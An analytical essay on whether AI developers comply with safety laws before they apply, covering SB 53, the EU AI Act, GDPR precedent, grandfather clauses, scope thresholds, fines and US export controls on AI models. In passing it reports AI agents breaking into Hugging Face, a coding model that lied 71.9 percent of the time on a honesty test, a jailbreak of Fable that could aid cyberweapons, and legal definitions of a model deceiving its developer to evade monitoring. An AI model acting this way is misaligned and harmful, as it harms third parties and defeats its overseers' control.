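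Small penalties can also tempt a company not to comply at all. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares that with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, is much larger. But a post on the AI Futures blog, run by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argues that even this would look small to a company that was close to AGI and barely cared about sales.

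Competition is a further reason to wait. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A law removes this problem once it binds everyone. A company that complies before then takes on burdens its competitors don't, so early compliance is least likely where it would slow down a product.

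### What developers published for SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December and said it complied with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect.

| Developer | First voluntary framework | Framework for SB 53 |
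|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | New document, 19 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | By May 2024 | New document, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | No separate document; existing one revised 17 April 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Existing one revised 30 December 2025 |

The middle column matters more than the last one. OpenAI's late date does not show that it broke the law, because its older Preparedness Framework was already public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before SB 53 passed. California's legislators wrote in the law itself that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of legal rules and cases). Anthropic likewise described the law as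 formalising what responsible developers already did. The existence of these frameworks is therefore very weak evidence that SB 53 changed developers' conduct before it bound them.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 lets a company choose the standards in its framework but then requires it to follow them. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These requirements give a company a reason to promise less in a legally required framework than in a voluntary one.

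Gallagher thinks Anthropic did this. In its older Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to add specific safeguards when a model reached specific abilities. The new framework has risk tiers but, in Gallagher's account, ties no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept the older policy as a voluntary one, explaining that it might go beyond what the law required. Then in February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

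Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law did not protect Anthropic's promise to pause, because that promise was not in the legal document. Had it been there, Anthropic could still have dropped it, but would have had to publish a justification. If a coming law leads companies to separate their strict promises from their enforceable ones, A could even be slightly negative.

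OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is better evidence of a positive effect. In 2025 the AI Futures blog observed that no company's framework covered all four risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's framework covers all four, though OpenAI concedes that its work on manipulation is at an early stage. OpenAI describes the framework as designed to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, including California's and the EU's. It published the framework after the EU duties took effect but two months before the AI Office could fine anyone.

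### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission released it in July 2025, about three weeks before those duties applied. Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. TechInformed reported that xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach", and that no Chinese companies were on the list.

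Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, and Meta was still not among them. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

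Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore good evidence that a company expected the Act to matter, but much weaker evidence of what it did next.

How signatories behaved after signing is harder to establish. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* presents OpenAI's work under the Code as based on testing the company had done for years, which makes it difficult to credit the Code for that work. OpenAI had been a signatory for almost a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents promptly, but Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post. This case suggests that, while the AI Office still lacked its powers, signing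 did not ensure the openness that European politicians expected.

The AI Futures blog argues more hopefully that measures companies adopt for the Code may prove "sticky". A company that has built a competent safety team and worked out how its models could cause a disaster has little reason to discard either, even if the EU later loses its influence over the company. This seems right for measures that cost little to keep, but Anthropic's promise to pause, which could have been extremely expensive to keep, lasted less than three years.

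### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law starting to apply. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this rating should have triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that its own wording had been ambiguous. It admitted it had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

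Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time and argued the limit did not apply to it. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test, and cited the older model's evaluation. A spokesperson later said Google had done additional safety tests.

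Gallagher works for an organisation that campaigns on these issues, and each company had an answer. But all the disputes arose because the companies wrote the rules loosely and then interpreted them alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, who had argued in 2022 for influencing developers instead of governments, co-wrote it. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 percent.

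These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" even for important steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Asking the companies does not solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, relying on the company's own survey answers. It gave this rating about three months after the release of the coding model that exceeded the limit on lying.

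The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, because most frameworks are new, companies publish little and nobody conducts standardised audits. Evidence on earlier voluntary promises is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Poor protection of weights is a problem that a late law would do little to fix, because nobody can reliably undo a theft.

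Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement of the law has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Auditors before the audit law

Some AI companies may hire outside auditors before any state requires them to. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, set that deadline. Illinois will not require audits until 1 January 2028, so the companies would have auditors a year before the state's requirement begins.

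Illinois should not get credit for the whole of that year, because the companies may have wanted to please the White House or to reassure the public after the attack on Hugging Face. Hiring an auditor is also only the first step in an audit, and the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. Illinois would deserve more of the credit if the companies asked their new auditors to check the specific things its law will require.

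### How websites prepared for the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers a much larger sample. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, so companies had two years to prepare. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites at least monthly from January to October 2018 and used the Internet Archive to recover older privacy policies.

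More than 60 percent of sites made no change to their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half changed them in the last month before the law applied. About 15 percent had made no change since the law was adopted. Between January and the end of May 2018, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 to 84.5 percent, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent. From June to November, each share rose by only about one more percentage point.

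*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) measured the jump in cookie banners more precisely. On 3,674 websites, the share with a banner rose from 38.9 percent in the last scan before 25 May to 61.9 percent in the first scan after it. Software for managing users' consent spread more slowly. Among 4,385 sites, 0.7 percent had adopted it by May 2017, 5.5 percent by May 2018 and 22.2 percent by December 2019. Three-quarters of the sites that adopted it by the end of 2019 therefore did so after May 2018, when the law began to apply.

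The GDPR had less effect on what websites did with people's data. Degeling and colleagues found that the average site used about 3.5 outside tracking services in January 2018 and that this had not changed significantly by June. But they had no comparison group, so they could have missed an effect if tracking would otherwise have increased.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared 294 EU and non-EU publishers using a "difference-in-differences" design, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The paper tested this method by repeating the analysis as if the law had started in each of 11 earlier months. Ten of these tests showed no significant effect. The test for April 2018, the month before the law took effect, showed a reduction of about 1.9 trackers per EU publisher (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to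 3.0). The paper interprets this as some publishers preparing shortly before the deadline.

Larger changes may have come later. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cites a study by Urban and colleagues that found websites' connections to third parties fell by about 40 percent after the GDPR came into force.

So a two-year warning produced about a month of visible preparation, most of it written text. If AI developers behaved the same way, the 18 months before the Illinois audits would bring little benefit until December 2027. Anthropic and xAI did publish their California documents in the last two weeks before the deadline.

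But the comparison with the GDPR probably understates how much a few large AI companies would do before a law binds them. Many of the websites were small, and a site owner can rewrite a privacy policy in an afternoon. A developer that has to secure its model weights or arrange an independent audit can't leave everything to the last month. Journalists and regulators also watch each large developer much more closely than they watched the 6,759 websites. The GDPR is a better guide to when AI companies will publish documents than to when they will start expensive engineering work.

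### What a postponement does to preparation

Six days before the first group of high-risk duties was due to apply, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. A company that had finished preparing by then had done the work 16 months early, while a competitor that had waited could delay the spending.

The damage from the postponement depends on how much companies had already done. If they behaved like the websites, most had left the work until July 2026, and those that expected the delay could leave it undone. The postponement would then mainly have moved the last-minute work to November 2027. Companies that had spent a year building testing systems might keep them, because they had already spent much of the money and customers might still want the results.

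The delay in technical standards also limited how well anyone could prepare, because a company that guesses at a missing standard may have to redo its work. Once the standards are available, an extra 16 months could improve compliance, although the protection would start later.

The postponement may do more harm to other laws. A company that sees legislators move one deadline at the last moment may reasonably expect them to weaken or abandon another law. In the example above, waiting became cheaper once a company put the chance of repeal above 23 percent. If its estimate of that chance for the next law rises from 15 to 30 percent, it will stop preparing early even though that law has not changed. Legislators who want early compliance therefore have a reason to set dates they can keep, even if those dates are later.

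### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Counting safety frameworks before and after SB 53 can't separate the law's effect from a trend that began in 2023. Researchers would normally compare the covered companies with similar ones outside the law. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under its main duties, and these include the world's leading developers, so smaller companies would be a poor comparison.

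Researchers could instead compare safety measures within each company. They would track investment in the measures that SB 53 newly requires, such as reporting incidents to the state, and in those it leaves voluntary. If a company invested equally in both before the law passed, then invested more in the required ones between September 2025 and January 2026, the law would be the likely reason. Researchers should count things that cost money, such as staff and tests, because the websites changed their texts much more readily than their tracking.

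The European postponement allows a stronger test, because it changed the date for many companies at once. Researchers could compare companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU with similar companies that sell it only elsewhere. Suppose that before the postponement became likely, the share with a working risk-management system grew by 3 percentage points a month among the EU sellers and 1 point among the others. If it then grew by 1 point a month in both groups, the approaching deadline would have accounted for about 2 points of the EU sellers' earlier monthly growth. If the EU sellers' share instead kept growing by 3 points, they were probably preparing for some other reason, such as customer demand.

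## How current AI laws treat a system that arrives before they apply

Some laws have a grandfather clause, which exempts products that already existed when the law began to apply, or gives them more time to comply. A company can therefore avoid or delay compliance by launching its product before the deadline. If a developer released the model that makes AI transformative the day before a law applied, its legal obligations for that model the next day would differ sharply between Europe and the American states.

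### The European grandfather clauses

Article 111 of the AI Act covers AI already on the European market. The table follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

| AI already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
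| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's own large databases, such as the one for visas | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
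| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |

Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk AI under Annex III of the EU AI Act. If one company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 and a rival sells its first on 3 December, only the rival has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the software against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the date of the first unit determines whether the requirement applies, so a single lawful sale on 1 December would let the first company keep selling the same design without an assessment, even in 2035.

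If the company significantly changes the design, say in March 2029, the exemption ends and the company must meet all the high-risk duties from then on. If the software is meant for public employers, the company has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

Until then, the exemption covers continuing duties as well as the assessment before sale, so the maker of an unchanged older system does not have to monitor it or report serious incidents under the high-risk rules.

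Postponing the high-risk duties therefore also postponed the cut-off for the exemption, which was 2 August 2026 before the Omnibus. Under the old date, a recruitment system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but now it may never have to.

Fast progress in AI makes the exemption less valuable, because a company that freezes its design will soon be selling an outdated product. But the company might keep its own software and replace only the AI model underneath. Article 111 does not specify whether that would be a significant change in design, so authorities and courts will have to decide. If they decide it isn't, a company could put a far more capable model into an exempt product and keep the exemption.

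The Act's bans have no such exemption. The new ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images, for example, also covers apps that were already on sale.

Transformative AI would probably be a general-purpose model, and the clause does much less harm for those models. Only models released before 2 August 2025 get extra time, and by December 2026 those were at least 16 months old. If a company released transformative AI in Europe tomorrow, the duties on general-purpose models would apply immediately. A recruitment tool built on that model could still be exempt from the high-risk duties if it went on sale before December 2027.

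### How the state laws reach older models

The American laws place most of their duties on the developer, so the release date of a particular model matters less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. This includes companies that trained their models before the law applied. Their safety frameworks have to cover their frontier models, with no exception for older ones.

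Suppose a large developer releases the decisive model, A, on 31 December 2026, the day before the New York law applies. From the next day, the developer must follow a published framework that covers A, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to the state. It must also register before it can lawfully keep operating A in New York.

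One of a large developer's duties is to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. New York did not yet require this on 31 December, so the developer must publish a report on A only if it later releases a substantially modified version. If it releases a successor, B, in April 2027, it must publish a report on B.

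Suppose a company releases a frontier model every four months, and this rule takes effect one day after the release of A. The rule then first applies to the company's next model, almost four months later. That delay matters little if A is only the first of several dangerous models, but it matters a great deal if the developer has published A's weights, or if A causes the disaster that the report might have helped to prevent. However, California has required the same report since January 2026, so the developer would have needed one for A anyway. Near-identical state laws are useful because one can cover a gap left by another.

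The reporting requirement is also a weak pre-deployment rule, because a developer can publish an alarming assessment of B and release B the same day unless its own framework forbids it.

### The duties sorted by when they bind

The next table sorts the main duties in the four laws. Each duty would apply to a model released after the duty takes effect, if the model met the law's definitions, so the last column covers only models and systems already on the market by then.

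| When the duty falls due | Duty | Where | Does it bind an older model or system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for each design | Conformity assessment of high-risk AI | EU | Not until the design changes significantly |
| With each new model | Technical documentation of general-purpose models | EU | Yes, by August 2027 |
| With each new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Not until a substantial modification |
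| Continuing | Monitoring high-risk AI and reporting serious incidents | EU | Not until the design changes significantly |
| Continuing | Reporting serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | EU | Yes, by August 2027 |
| Continuing | Following a safety framework and reviewing it every year | California, New York, Illinois (from 2028) | Yes |
| Continuing | Reporting critical safety incidents | California (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) | Yes |
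| Continuing | Summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Yes |
| Continuing | Protection of whistleblowers | EU, California, Illinois | Yes |
| Continuing | Registration | New York, Illinois | Yes |
| Every year | Independent audit | Illinois (from 2028) | Yes |

Most of the state duties keep their value even if they take effect after transformative AI arrives. But some require less than their names suggest, and incident reporting is the clearest example. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, counts the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. Under these laws, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone had been hurt, which may be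 long after the best chance to recover the copies.

A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last reportable case is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have been reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

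The Illinois audits come late, but an auditor can examine how a company has treated a model it released years earlier. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to unredacted documents and barred developers from tying the auditors' pay to the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements. But those requirements include following a framework the company wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

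New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to the employee who used it, although the law firm says Illinois goes beyond California in requiring them. These requirements help with an older model because an employee can report a danger at any time, including one that nobody noticed before release.

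### Which laws reach internal use

All three state laws apply before a model is released. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model will circumvent human oversight. The developer must also review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

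Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to a different one. If staff began using the decisive model on 2 January and the next summary was due on 31 March, a three-week dangerous period would be over before the state heard about the model. The developer would have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovered a critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but none of the three laws provides for an order to stop using the model.

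The EU's AI Act is weaker on models that companies use only internally. Its duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. A developer that used a transformative model only for its own AI research could argue that the Act did not cover it.

### How the scope tests can fail

A continuing duty has no effect if the law doesn't cover the company or the model. The state laws set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for frontier models and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both tests suit the industry of 2026, in which the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing and come mostly from rich companies, but transformative AI could change both conditions.

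Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today will have equivalents below the legal threshold in just over two years, and a model that takes twice the threshold amount will have them in about eight months. The leading companies will probably keep using more computing, so the threshold should still catch their largest models. It is more likely to miss companies that copy those models using less computing.

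The compute threshold could also miss a leading company's next model. Suppose model A helps its developer find much better algorithms, and the developer then trains model B from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations. B may be more capable than A, but it isn't a frontier model under the state laws, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. If the developer had instead made B by further training A, the computing used to train A would also count, and the laws would cover B.

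The test counts only the computing power used in training. A company that runs a million copies of a model has the same duties under it as one that runs ten, even though the million copies could do far more research or damage.

Many of the companies that control AI after its release are also outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or license other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. The law therefore places no duties on companies that only host large open models, or on thieves who run a stolen model, since they did not train it either.

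The revenue test for large developers is $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up earns $50 million in 2027, releases the decisive model in January 2028 and earns $5 billion that year. It would not count as a large developer until 1 January 2029, and its first Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April. In 2028 it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. But in all three states, the fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face the main penalties during the most important year. A company that kept its best model internal and sold very little might never reach $500 million, unless it belonged to a richer group, whose revenue would count.

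All three laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the federal government took over or funded the most important AI work, some of the state duties might no longer apply.

The drafters did anticipate that a developer might ignore the danger of helping someone make a weapon because an open model already gives the same help. They excluded information that a model provides from catastrophic risk only if people can already find it somewhere other than an AI model.

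Governments can update the tests, though not quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change them. In the EU, the strictest duties on general-purpose models apply above a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which the European Commission can amend without a new law. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities, which is a better safeguard than any fixed threshold against powerful later models that take less compute to train.

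### Penalties and developers' revenue

The next table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of two imaginary companies. It treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| Maximum fine | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York or Illinois | 18 hours of revenue | 26 minutes |
| $3 million for each later violation in New York or Illinois | 2 days | 79 minutes |
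| 3 percent of turnover for breaking the EU's duties on general-purpose models | 11 days | 11 days |
| 7 percent of turnover for breaking an EU ban | 26 days | 26 days |

The state fines could add up if a company committed many violations, but the laws do not specify whether ignoring a framework for 100 days counts as one violation or 100. Failing to register in New York costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees owed. Bad publicity or a lost government contract might affect a large developer more than any of these fines.

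The drafters of an earlier version of the New York bill deliberately limited penalties by capping fines below the level that would ruin a company and barring private lawsuits. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, defended the bill partly for those reasons. Frazier had objected that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib replied that any given fine hurts a small company more, so the objection would apply to almost any law. This is true of fixed sums, but the EU largely avoids the problem by basing fines on a percentage of turnover.

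Salib's main argument was that accepting an imperfect state law was safer than waiting for Congress to pass a better one. He thought Congress was unlikely to do so soon, and language models had gone from being useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in four years. He also predicted that other states could copy a good law instead of writing conflicting ones, which is roughly what happened after California passed SB 53.

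But New York's final law is weaker than the bill he defended. That bill allowed fines of $10 million to $30 million and required developers to use appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. The final law has much smaller fines and no such general duty, so developers have to do only what their own frameworks promise. The duty would have been especially useful for a model released before the law applied, because the developer would have had to keep its safeguards appropriate as new dangers came to light.

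### Law with no application date to wait for

Some existing laws would apply to a transformative AI system from its first day. Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm that someone else wrongfully caused, and criminal law punishes fraud, hacking and killing regardless of the tools the offender used. Neither depends on how much computing power a model took to train or how much its developer earns.

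The state AI laws leave these older rules in place. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, and the New York and Illinois laws have matching clauses. A developer that complies fully can therefore still face a negligence claim. Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the AI laws' reporting and framework duties, but victims suing for negligence might use the company's published framework as evidence of the precautions it knew were necessary.

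Criminal law works well against a person who uses AI to commit a crime, but less well when AI acts by itself. Serious crimes usually require proof of what a person intended or knew. The state laws reflect this difficulty in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. If AI agents break into a company's computers without being told to, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the attack. They would then have to show that someone at the developer was criminally reckless or negligent, where the law allows such a charge.

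Tort law has a different weakness. It deters a company by making it pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would cost H and the company has assets of W, then:

- the precaution is worth Δp × H to society
- it saves the company at most Δp × W in expected damages if H is larger than W

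Suppose a company with $20 billion could lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society should be willing to spend up to 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion on this. The company can pay at most $20 billion, so it would save only 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million in expected damages, and liability gives it a reason to spend just a fiftieth as much. If the disaster would instead do $1 billion in damage, the company could pay in full, and the precaution would be worth $10 million to both the company and society.

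Even these figures are optimistic, since they hold only if victims can prove who caused the harm and courts still function afterwards. A start-up with few assets has less to lose, and a company that expects to win control of an economy may accept the risk of bankruptcy. The threat of prison could deter its executives when damages would not, but only if they thought a prosecutor could prove the case. A legislature could put more money at stake by requiring developers to carry insurance, but that would need a new statute with its own application date.

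## Whether governments can still control chips, access and successor models

A government can use a power it already has within a day, while a statute on insurance would have no effect until the date it starts to apply. In June 2026 the US government used a 2018 export law to take two of the most capable AI models out of use within hours. This is the best evidence so far on whether a state can still compel developers once powerful systems exist.

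### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order said explicitly that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Six days later an article in Just Security, a journal on law and national security, predicted that courts would quickly block any permit requirement that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

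The Commerce Department has claimed the power to cut off access to AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the department's letter to Anthropic, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week and offered the more advanced Mythos to only a few customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

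The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response for the controls. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow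 and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. It also complained that the letter specified no national security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Outsiders still can't tell whether the government averted a serious danger or overreacted.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and both models returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The withdrawal worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it could control, was subject to American law and obeyed an order it disagreed with. Other governments had no such power. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, points out that the order angered Europeans and took the models away from people who were using them to defend against cyberattacks.

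### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence use was at issue.

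Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. That rule plainly covers an employee who works with a model's weights. But an ordinary user of Fable only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it.

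The department could reply that access does give the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on millions of the original model's answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this reply would probably fail. The rule on releases to foreigners excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

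A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The restriction had lasted 18 days despite its doubtful legal basis. Although its view of the law may have been right, *Just Security* misjudged how quickly the courts would act.

The rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable, and it seems to fit a model with published weights even better. Export law is therefore least useful against the models that are hardest to recall. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

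### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had agreed to it.

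OpenAI complied without any legal order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing fits, but OpenAI had been showing the government its model for about a month, so some of its cooperation began before the letter to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits. The threat may therefore better explain why OpenAI accepted such strict limits than why it cooperated at all.

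Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

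An ordinary licensing law would answer such questions by setting out what an applicant has to show, how long the authority may take and where to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American arrangement the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. The secrecy also reduces early compliance, since a company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. For example, a start-up that expects to have a covered model next year may not know what tests to run.

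Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets its own party's national committee use a new model before an election but withholds it from the other party. Nothing in the public record suggests this has happened, but nobody outside the government could easily check whether it had.

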